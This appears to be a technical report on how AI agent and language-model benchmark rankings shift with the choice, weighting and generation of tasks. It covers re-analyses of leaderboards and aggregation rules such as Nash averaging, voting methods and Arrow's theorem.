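Designers of a generator can misjudge which of its environments are difficult. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used AI coding agents to write text-based game worlds from 100 short themes, at an average cost of about $4 each. It then tested seven language models on 36 selected worlds, and their average scores ranged from 12% to 49% of the estimated maximum reward.

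In eight of the worlds, the descriptions deliberately contradict the rules. For example, poison might restore health while water reduces it. The researchers expected these "inverse" worlds to be harder, but the models averaged 40.7% in them, compared with 34.9% in the other 28.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took ordinary worlds and reversed only what the agent saw. In one world, for instance, they swapped the symbols for walls and open floor but kept the old legend. Scores fell by 68.8%. They concluded that misleading descriptions make a world harder, and that the generator had probably made the inverse worlds simpler in other ways. The detailed results cover one model in three worlds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the experiment shows that comparing two groups of generated environments can mislead, because the groups may differ in ways nobody intended.

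The models' order changed little between ordinary and inverse worlds, with 2 of the 21 pairs of models swapping places (Kendall's tau of 0.81). One of those pairs, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was less than a point apart in the ordinary worlds. The leader also changed with the type of reward. OpenAI's o3 led GPT-5 by 4.9 points in worlds that reward only final success, but trailed it by 1.0 point in worlds where rewards accumulate. A one-point gap over 18 worlds is too small to establish that GPT-5 is better in those worlds.

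Part of this stability comes from how the researchers selected the worlds. Before choosing the final 36, they tested each world with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3.1. They discarded any world where the weaker model consistently scored higher, on the grounds that the world's rewards were close to random. The published pass rates imply that this removed 22 of 87 working worlds. Some of those probably did have faulty rewards, but the rule would also remove any world where the weaker model was actually better at the task. A ranking on the remaining worlds is therefore poor evidence that stronger models stay ahead whatever the generator produces.

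### An online shop whose tools change

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that help customers of a simulated online shop. Its system, ProEvolve, represents the shop as a network whose points are pieces of information, such as a customer's number or the contents of an order. The links include the tools that lead from one piece to another.

The original shop has 51 tools. A language model proposes changes to the network in three steps, and the system then updates the shop's code and data to match:

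1. Add a new capability, such as paying in instalments.
2. Add shortcuts, such as a tool that retrieves a customer's purchase history directly.
3. Remove some of the tools or information.

Li and colleagues repeated this process 50 times, which gave 200 versions of the shop, including the original, with 15 tasks each. The table gives the average share of a task's steps that each model completed.

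| Model | Original | New capability | Shortcuts | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Qwen came first in the original shop and last after the second and third changes. Between the original and the version with shortcuts, 6 of the 10 pairs of models changed order, which gives a tau of −0.2. The ranking changed much more than in AutoEnv.

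The published table has no margins of error. If each score came from 100 pass/fail tasks, the standard error of a gap between two models would be about 7 points, so Qwen's 3-point lead over GPT-5 in the original shop would be very weak evidence that it was better. But with shortcuts, Qwen trailed GPT-5 by 31 points. That 34-point swing would be more than three times its own standard error, so the models' relative performance probably did change, although it is uncertain which of them was best in the original shop. After the tools were removed, the top three models were within a point of each other, so their order is almost meaningless.

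The cause of the change is harder to identify. Li and colleagues treat the difference between versions as a measure of particular abilities, such as coping with missing tools. But each version has its own tasks, which the system generates from the modified network. GPT-5's rise from 56% to 77% could mean that it uses shortcuts well, that the new tasks suit it, or both. Giving the models the same customer requests before and after a change, wherever the requests still make sense, would help separate these explanations.

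GPT-5 made an average of 8.1 tool calls per task in the original shop and 20.6 after tools were removed, although it completed fewer steps. According to Li and colleagues, it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. This suggests that the missing tools caused at least part of its decline, though the new tasks may also have contributed.

### Rankings that stayed the same

In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) provide the strongest evidence of a stable ranking, although only for the top two places. They tested nine language models on 80 simulated scientific systems, four from each of 20 domains such as ecology, mechanics and networks. In an ecology task, for example, the agent might see measurements of two populations that compete for a resource hidden from the agent.

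A program generates each system's equations from a private seed, so the models can't have seen them in training. The agent runs experiments within a limited budget, proposes equations, and gets back the best-fitting parameter values. It solves the task if its final equations accurately predict new experiments, including ones outside the range it could explore.

GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Because all the models faced the same systems, Ji and colleagues could compare them system by system. GPT solved 12 that Claude did not, and Claude solved 2 that GPT did not, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.013). Claude's lead over the third-placed model was also significant, but no pair among the other seven differed significantly.

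Removing any one or two domains would not change the top two places. Each domain has four systems, so removing two can reduce GPT's lead over Claude by at most 8 systems, from 10 to 2. Claude led the third-placed model by 14 systems, so it would stay second.

Ji and colleagues also give results for four broader kinds of system, which make a stronger check possible.

| | Change over time (36) | Vary over space and time (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random processes (16) |
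|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Best of the other seven | 8 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

On every kind, GPT did at least as well as Claude, and Claude did at least as well as every other model. GPT therefore ranks first and Claude second whatever weight testers give to the four kinds, although some extreme weightings could tie them with each other or with another model. However, a generator that favoured the particular systems that only Claude solved would put Claude first.

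The lower places are much less secure. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash came seventh overall, but would move up to fourth if testers dropped the static and causal systems, because it solved none of those 16 systems. Muse Spark 1.3, which came third, solved 7 of them but only 1 of the 16 random processes, compared with DeepSeek's 5. These differences could reflect what each model is good at, but they could also be partly luck, since a comparison of nine models on four kinds of system will produce some large gaps.

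Scores vary even when the generator stays the same. In three rounds on 20 systems, one from each domain, GPT solved 11, 13 and 13, while Claude solved 9, 8 and 12. Claude's best round beat GPT's worst, so a single run of each model on these systems could have ranked Claude above GPT, the reverse of their order in the full test. Results on individual systems vary more than these totals suggest, since a second attempt by GPT or Claude gave the same result as the first on only 78% of systems.

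Noise alone can also reorder a ranking. In another benchmark, Accelerate Bench, the rankings from repeated rounds agreed with a tau of 0.79 to 0.86, so about 7% to 10% of pairs of agents changed order without any change in the test distribution. This share depends on how closely matched the agents are, so it isn't a general threshold. But it is close to the 2 pairs in 21 that changed order between AutoEnv's ordinary and inverse worlds, and far below the 6 in 10 that changed when ProEvolve added shortcuts to the shop.

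## Re-analyses of existing leaderboards

Experiments that change a generator are expensive because every agent has to attempt new tasks. But many leaderboards already have results for dozens of agents on dozens or hundreds of tasks. Researchers can use these results to study how a ranking depends on the choice of tasks without running any agent again.

Researchers who re-analyze a leaderboard start with a table of scores with a row for each agent and a column for each task. They pick some of the tasks, rank the agents by their average score on those tasks, and compare this ranking with the one from the full test, using Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho. They repeat this for many subsets to see how much the ranking varies. They can also give the tasks new weights, or test the same agents on replacement tasks.

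Scores on a subset of tasks always agree to some extent with scores on the full test, because the full test includes the subset. Even if agents' results on different tasks were unrelated, their average on half of the tasks would correlate at about 0.71 with their average on all of them. For k tasks out of m, the correlation would be √(k/m). A correlation of 0.7 between half a test and the whole is therefore no evidence that the tasks measure a common ability.

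### SuperGLUE and ImageNet

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to the results of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Six different models ranked first on at least one of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, and the combinations produced almost 60 different orders of the top three models.

That figure somewhat exaggerates the instability, because any swap counts as a new order, even between two nearly tied models. Near-ties were probably common, since many of the 55 models were variants of one basic design. Still, six different models ranked first, depending on which half of the test was used.

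Two years earlier, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had found a far more stable ranking. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify what a photograph shows. They took 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid people to check them under the original instructions. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their order barely changed. A model's new accuracy was close to

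1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a gap of 10 points between two models typically became a gap of about 11. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were slightly harder, since they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

The ImageNet team tried to reproduce the original test distribution, while Dehghani and colleagues changed which kinds of task counted. The ImageNet models' original scores also ranged from 21% to 83%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places. The order did change at the top, where the gaps were small. The original leader, with 82.9%, fell to third, and the model in fourth place, with 82.5%, rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new photographs.

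Reweighting a single test can also reorder models. When Kovatchev and Lease sorted the SQuAD questions into ten sets by how much the human labellers had disagreed, nine sets gave a significantly different ranking of the 125 models. Sorting by length changed the ranking in only two of ten sets, and chance alone would change it in about one in twenty. These are extreme mixes, since each set contains only a tenth of the range, and a new generator would usually change the mix less. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares rankings for separate languages and kinds of task with rankings from random splits. The separate rankings contain more pairs in which one model is almost certain to beat the other, so a single overall ranking hides some clear differences.

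### Shorter tests for agents

An agent can take many steps per task, which makes a shorter test attractive. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks with results for 13 to 101 agents each. Running one agent on seven of them typically costs about $800. An agent here is a model plus its harness, so a shorter test has to work for new harnesses as well as new models. Ndzomga therefore chose tasks using some agents' results and checked the ranking on other agents, including some with an unfamiliar harness and some that joined the leaderboard later.

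The proposed rule keeps only tasks with a past success rate between 30% and 70%. The table compares this rule with random task subsets of the same size. The figures are Spearman's rho between each subset's ranking and the full test's ranking, averaged over the different checks except in the last column.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Middling tasks | Random tasks | Random tasks, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
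| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 77 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 27 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 81 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SWE-bench Mini (software repair) | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
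| CoreBench Hard (reproducing research) | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Random subsets usually preserve most of the ranking, but an unlucky draw can give a value as low as 0.54, on Online Mind2Web. That is about what 86 of the 300 tasks would give if results on different tasks were unrelated. The average for middling tasks was 0.01 to 0.12 higher than for random subsets on six benchmarks and the same on the seventh. Middling tasks also never fell below 0.87 in any check, but comparing the lowest values is less fair because 0.54 is the worst of hundreds of random draws, while the rule for choosing middling tasks produces only one set per check.

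Choosing tasks carefully made no difference on Terminal-Bench, which had by far the most agents and five attempts per task. It helped most on Online Mind2Web and CoreBench Hard, which had fewer agents and mostly one attempt per task.

As in the ImageNet study, rankings held up better than scores. Ndzomga also predicted each agent's full-test score from the shorter tests, and measured the predictions by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. For agents with an unfamiliar harness, the best selection methods reached an R² of only 0.65, although rho was 0.92. Tau was 0.80, so about one pair of agents in ten was in the wrong order.

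### Why middling tasks carry the most information about order

A task that every agent solves, or that every agent fails, adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose 20 agents, which make 190 pairs, each attempt a task once. If 10 of them solve it, there are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs in which one agent solves the task and the other fails. If only 2 solve it, there are 2 × 18 = 36 such pairs.

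If a fraction p of n agents succeed at a task, there are n²p(1 − p) pairs in which one agent succeeds and the other fails. The product p(1 − p) is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls to half that maximum at about 15% and 85%. Sampling For Learnability uses this product to choose training levels. It also measures how much a task reveals about an agent's ability in a simple version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker.

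Some of the separated pairs will be in the wrong order, because a weak agent can succeed by luck. Luck matters more on very hard tasks, where there are few other successes to outweigh the lucky ones. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks, the average rho fell to 0.64.

Tasks of medium difficulty reproduce the full ranking well partly because they produce most of the differences in the full scores. They aren't necessarily the most important tasks. If only one agent can solve the hardest tasks, a test that omits them gives that agent no credit for this ability.

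A task's success rate also depends on which agents have attempted it. As agents improve, middling tasks become easy and stop separating the best agents. Ndzomga's Terminal-Bench data covers only three and a half months, and he recommends running the full test again after a large jump in capability. The rule also needs enough middling tasks to choose from. SciCode, the eighth benchmark, has only four middling tasks out of 65, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results. Random sets of four SciCode tasks gave a rho as low as −0.19.

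### A subset that ranks well can misjudge scores

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) covers ten agent benchmarks and considers two other uses for a shorter test, estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures. It does not measure rankings. The table shows median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, where each method chose 100 of the 500 tasks.

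| How the 100 tasks were chosen | Error in estimated success rate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27 |
| Success rates closest to 50% | 12.6 points | 40 |
| Spread across categories of task | 1.8 points | 29 |
| Hardest, according to an AI model's ratings | 25.8 points | 53 |

The typical agent solved about 73% of the full test but scored much lower on tasks that only about half of the agents solve. On GAIA, where the typical success rate was close to 50%, tasks of that difficulty gave a slightly more accurate estimate than random ones (an error of 5.0 points, compared with 5.9).

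These results don't contradict those of Ndzomga, who advises against reporting raw scores from the shorter test. But testers who want to know whether an agent passes a threshold can't use tasks chosen for ranking unless they correct for how those tasks were selected. Otherwise, they need a representative sample.

Some selection rules also make a ranking look more consistent than it is. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose judging questions partly by whether larger models in a family do better on them than smaller ones. Using 35% of the questions from 15 benchmarks, they ranked models in almost the same order as the full tests did, with an average tau of 0.93. But when they repeatedly redrew the questions, the average tau between the resulting rankings was only 0.69, so about 15% of pairs of models changed order between two draws. Like AutoEnv's filter, such a rule can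 also remove questions on which a smaller model really is better.

### Unequal preparation

Even tests of similar abilities can produce different rankings. Qian and colleagues calculated the average tau between each of their 15 benchmarks and the others in the same field, and got values from 0.52 to 0.79.

One explanation is that some models have had more training for a particular kind of test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from leakage, where a model has been trained on the actual test questions. Developers may legitimately train a model on material that resembles a test, but this gives it an advantage over models without that training. They propose training every model on the same relevant data before testing it.

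In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained a separate copy of each of 61 models on the training questions from each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models. They then compared the rankings from different benchmarks.

| Average Kendall's tau | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
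| Pairs of language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, the share of model pairs that changed order between two benchmarks fell from about 24% to 12%. Unequal preparation therefore seems to be a major cause of disagreement between these tests, though not the only one. Similar preparation may also help explain why the ImageNet rankings were so stable, since image classifiers of that period were usually trained on the same images.

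The effect may be smaller elsewhere for several reasons. The largest of the 61 models has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so many pairs differ greatly in strength even after the same preparation. The researchers also left out six benchmarks where training went wrong, for instance because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. Most of the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and none requires an agent to act over many steps.

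Equal preparation also changes what the test measures. The test then shows which model would be best after further training, which helps someone who plans to adapt a model. Someone who wants to use a model as released still needs the original ranking.

The result can also depend on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% across sources. Their alternative trains the model on only one example with a known answer, then on the test questions themselves, treating its most common answer to each as correct. This also made the rankings from two mathematics tests more consistent.

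Wang and Heckel then compared a base model with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions originally led by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost disappeared after every model had gone through the procedure. The earlier training may have mostly taught familiarity with the test. However, the procedure is also training in mathematics, so it may have taught the base model some of the same skills. Models trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead.

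Equal preparation might also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models developers competing for places on a leaderboard and proves that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, because at least one developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If testers give every model the same training first, there is exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

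### A ranking checked against real changes

Most re-analyses compare one test with another. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) compares a ranking from generated environments with one based on real events. Its program simulates the call centres of 14 fictional banks. Language models forecast how changes such as cutting staff or introducing an AI voice agent would affect waiting times, costs and other outcomes. The models give a best estimate of each effect and a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

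The researchers then gave 12 models disguised descriptions of 33 changes at real organisations, including only information available before each change, and compared the models' forecasts with what happened. Only a third of the changes were at call centres, and almost half involved software teams that had adopted AI coding tools.

The two rankings of the models had a Spearman's rho of 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. The interval is lopsided because a different selection of real changes could easily weaken such strong agreement but could hardly improve it. Rho fell to 0.73 without the two changes from a US bank. The ranking on real changes is also uncertain, since a test of whether the 12 models differed at all gave p = 0.07.

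The simulation still predicted the better forecaster in 89% of pairs of models. LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two answers, did so in 60% of the pairs it covers, compared with 50% for guessing. A test built around the relevant skill was therefore much more informative than a general popularity ranking. However, the researchers added the LMArena comparison after seeing which models LMArena listed.

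Some of the agreement may come from how well the models judge their own uncertainty. Models whose ranges often contained the true effect in the simulation tended to have ranges that did so in the real cases too (rho of 0.78), and the scoring rewards this in both settings. The result applies only to forecasting. In the simulation, GPT-6 Luna forecast about as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, but its plans for the banks were worth far less. The study did not check whether the ranking of models by plan quality also holds in real organisations.

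### Missing tasks and wide gaps

Ndzomga calls benchmark tasks a convenience sample because nobody drew them at random from all the tasks that matter. Reweighting can't make up for kinds of task that are missing. For example, agents in WorkWorlds did worse when they had to search a whole company's records, and reweighting tasks that came with files chosen by experts could not have revealed how much worse.

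Agreement between two similar tests can therefore be misleading. In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 neural-network designs that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Two rankings of the designs on molecules unlike those in the training data, each using a different definition of "unlike", had a tau of 0.79. The first of these rankings had a tau of only 0.39 with the ranking on unfamiliar proteins, and −0.55 with the ranking when both the molecule and the protein were unfamiliar. One design came first in the first three tests but last when both were unfamiliar.

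The researchers retrained the designs for each test, so the reversal is not between fixed models. Differences in the amount of training data did not seem to explain it. Someone who had seen only the two tests with unfamiliar molecules would have concluded that the ranking was stable.

A high rank correlation can also result from wide gaps between agents' scores. Suppose 20 agents have scores spaced 5 points apart, and new tasks change the gap between any two of them by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, fewer than 4 of the 190 pairs will change order, so tau is about 0.96. If the scores are spaced only 1 point apart, the same change in tasks reverses about 29 pairs, and tau falls to 0.70.

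Leaderboards often list old and weak agents alongside the newest ones, which widens the gaps between scores and raises tau. Adding more weak agents would raise tau further without making the order of the top agents more reliable. Someone choosing among the top five should therefore calculate how often those five change places.

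## Ranking rules meant to depend less on the task mix

Most of the rankings discussed so far use average scores, which can change whenever the mix of tasks does. Researchers have proposed other ways of combining scores, some from game theory and some from voting theory. Each protects a ranking from certain changes to the set of tasks, but usually makes it depend on something else.

### A copied task

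Suppose a test has two tasks, and the testers then add an exact copy of task 2.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Average with a copy of task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The copy adds no information about either agent, but it puts B ahead. Exact copies are rare, but a generator can easily produce many tasks that test the same skill. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents that average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

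### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, a rule that calculates each task's weight from the agents' scores. They imagine a game in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. Both can choose at random, with any probabilities. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. An agent's rating is its average score when each task is weighted by its equilibrium probability.

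In the example, if the task player picks task 1 with probability x, A averages 0.4 + 0.5x and B averages 0.7 − 0.2x. The agent player will pick the agent with the higher average, so the task player chooses x to make that average as low as possible. This happens when the two averages are equal, at x = 3/7, and both agents get a rating of 0.61.

With the copy, task 1 keeps its probability of 3/7, and task 2 and its copy share the remaining 4/7. Both agents still score 0.61 however that 4/7 is split. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible, so task 2 and its copy get 2/7 each.

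The published version differs in a few details that don't affect this result. Each player chooses both a mix of agents and a mix of tasks, but that game splits into two copies of the simpler one. Elsewhere in the paper, Balduzzi and colleagues first subtract the overall mean from every score, which would shift all ratings equally. In their tests on Atari games, they rescale each game so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The same rescaling here would give the two tasks equal weight and both agents a rating of 0.5.

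So the copy no longer matters, but the rule can't rank either agent above the other, because 3/7 is the share of task 1 at which their averages are equal. It would be more informative to report that A leads whenever task 1 has more than 43% of the weight.

Nash averaging can also produce a winner rather than a tie. In the first example of this report, A solved 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and B solved 70% and 40%. Both do worse on hard tasks, so the task player always picks those, and B wins by 40% to 20% even if 99% of the tasks in the test are easy. Nash averaging therefore still uses a test distribution, but that distribution depends on which tasks the strongest agents find difficult.

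If a test includes one task on which every agent scores zero, the task player always picks it and all the agents tie at zero. This can also happen by bad luck when agents attempt each task once, pass or fail, and all happen to fail the same one. Testers can avoid this by averaging over groups of similar tasks first, but then the result depends on the grouping. A wins by 0.65 to 0.60 if tasks 1 and 2 count as one group, but the agents tie if the tasks count separately.

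### Few tasks and many ties

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one of the agents. Humans tied for first with the best AI agents. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that AI had appeared better than humans because the set contained too many games that suited current agents. That may be right, but the tie is weak evidence for it. All the agents that the agent player picks with nonzero probability have the same rating, so an agent can share first place by being unusually good at a few games that the others find hard.

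Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that, with eight AI agents on 54 Atari games, the rule gave weight to only four games. When they added human players and an agent that acts at random, four games again had all the weight, but only Breakout remained from the original four. Rescaling may explain part of this change, since a new best or worst agent on a game alters everyone's rescaled score.

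Nash averaging also gave a strange result on AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, but Nash averaging gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight and a household task the rest, which left GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating method of the same name that extends the idea to games with more than two players. To compare language models, it uses a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. The model players try to beat each other, while the task player tries to pick a task on which the two models' scores are far apart. The task player gains nothing from a task that every model fails, so there is no reason to pick it. Adding copies of tasks or models doesn't change the ratings. Neither does making a task harder by the same amount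 for every model, because only the gaps between scores count.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Each was particularly good at a different task. Marris and colleagues reasonably argue that ranking such models against each other requires further assumptions. Someone who has to choose one of the four still needs to decide which tasks matter.

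### When copies carry information

Lanctot and colleagues mainly object that a rule that ignores copies leaves testers no way to give important tasks more weight. A driving test centre in a city may use ten town routes for every country road because its candidates will mostly drive in town. A rule that ignores copies would discard that weighting. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

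How serious the objection is depends on why tasks are repeated. If designers included a thousand variants of one puzzle because they were easy to write, ignoring the repetition removes a bias. But if testers sample tasks from a company's records, the repeated tasks are the ones employees do often, and ignoring the repetition discards information about how useful an agent would be. Testers can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

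### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues instead treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and use a voting rule to combine the rankings. They compare nine rules, including these:

- **Plurality** counts how often each agent comes first.
- **Borda** gives an agent a point for every agent it beats on each task.
- **Copeland** compares agents in pairs and rewards those that win the most pairings. An agent wins a pairing if it does better on more tasks.

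An agent that wins all of its pairings is a *Condorcet winner*. Copeland always puts such an agent first, while plurality and Borda may not.

Voting doesn't require scores to share a scale, so testers can combine times, points and percentages. Nash averaging without rescaling, by contrast, would put all its weight on the Atari game Skiing, only because that game's scores are below −10,000. Voting also limits the influence of extreme scores, as the interquartile mean does.

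However, voting discards the size of each lead. In the two-task example, A and B get one vote each, although A's lead on task 1 is larger than B's on task 2. With the copy of task 2, B wins by two votes to one, so copied tasks can still change a ranking. Some voting rules are called "clone-proof", but the term refers to copies of agents, not tasks. Voting can also produce a different winner than averaging. If tasks like task 1 make up between 43% and 50% of a test, A has the higher average but B wins more tasks.

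Testers who use voting can give some tasks more votes than others. This answers the objection to Nash averaging, but it makes the ranking depend on the weights they choose. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) took each of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE and looked for task weights that would let it win or tie all its pairings. They found such weights for 10 systems, including T5, which would win or tie all its pairings if just two of the tasks shared all the weight. Dehghani and colleagues had found a similar dependence with averages on the same benchmark.

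The choice of voting rule can matter too. On SuperGLUE, the average and Borda put an AI system called ERNIE first, but plurality and Copeland put the human baseline first. On an older benchmark, GLUE, plurality left 25 of the 30 systems tied with at least one other. Lanctot and colleagues found more agreement between rules on Atari. Rainbow came first under all nine rules, and only A3C changed places relative to the other agents, ranking anywhere from second to fifth.

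### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule can have every property that testers might want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections around 1950, and Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks. When a benchmark combines rankings from at least three tasks, it can't meet all four of these conditions:

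1. No single task decides the order of every pair of models.
2. A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
3. The order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two, and not on which other models take part.
4. The rule works for any combination of rankings of three or more models.

Many benchmarks that combine rankings fail the third condition. Zhang and Hardt's example has nine tasks and three models:

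| Tasks | Order of three models | Order with model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

The benchmark counts how often each model beats another. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. Adding model 4 breaks the tie, even though every task still orders models 1 and 2 the same way. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six, so model 2 moves ahead by 19 wins to 16.

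The theorem is about adding models, not tasks, and it applies only to rules that use rankings alone. If a benchmark averages scores, a new model can't change the order of the others. But that order depends on how far apart the scores are on each task, which can change for reasons that have little to do with the models.

### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt therefore also test how sensitive benchmarks are to changes they consider irrelevant. They add weaker models to benchmarks that combine rankings, and for benchmarks that average scores, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this replacement brings the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order. If testers did this to 40% of the answers in task 1 of the earlier example, A's lead there would shrink from 0.4 to 0.24, and B's lead of 0.3 on task 2 would then put B ahead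 overall.

This affects the ranking in the same way as giving task 1 less weight. So when a benchmark averages scores, its sensitivity to random answers measures how much its ranking depends on the task mix.

Zhang and Hardt compare sensitivity with *diversity*, which is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Across 7 benchmarks that average scores and 11 that combine rankings, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. A benchmark made of copies of one task would be perfectly stable but have no diversity. Testers can measure both properties of their own benchmarks with *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation based on this research.

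Such a trade-off is to be expected for averages, because new weights can reverse the order of two models only if each model does better than the other on at least one task. However, Zhang and Hardt measure the largest ranking change they can produce, and ordinary changes to a benchmark may have much smaller effects.

### Benchmarks that escape the impossibility

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for any combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, study majority voting, in which one model ranks above another if it does better on more measures. Other models can't affect that comparison. But the results can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which leaves no ranking.

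Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that rule out such circles. One is *single-peakedness*, which means that the models can be lined up so that results on each measure peak at one model and get worse in both directions from there. With an odd number of measures, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking.

They looked for these patterns in results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Here the voters are measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length, not tasks. In 40.9% of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject. That figure was 99.0% when all the measures were versions of accuracy, but 33.1% when they included speed or length. The pattern was most common where the measures largely agreed anyway, which fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off. Most of the comparisons involved only three to five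 models. On OpenML, another collection of tests, 4 of 80 datasets had one of the three patterns, although majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40.

A consistent ranking can still depend on the weights. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, Gordienko and colleagues compare three models:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
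| Speed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

These rankings are single-peaked, and GPT-4-0613 wins because it beats each of the others on two of the three measures. Because single-peaked rankings avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, the order of two models doesn't depend on which others are included. It still depends on how much each measure counts. If accuracy counted three times, GPT-4-1106 would beat either rival by three votes to two.

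### Protection against a stated range of mixes

Lanctot and colleagues favour a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which gives each agent a probability instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that an agent drawn at random wins at least as often as it loses against any opponent. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, while agents that beat each other in a cycle share the probability.

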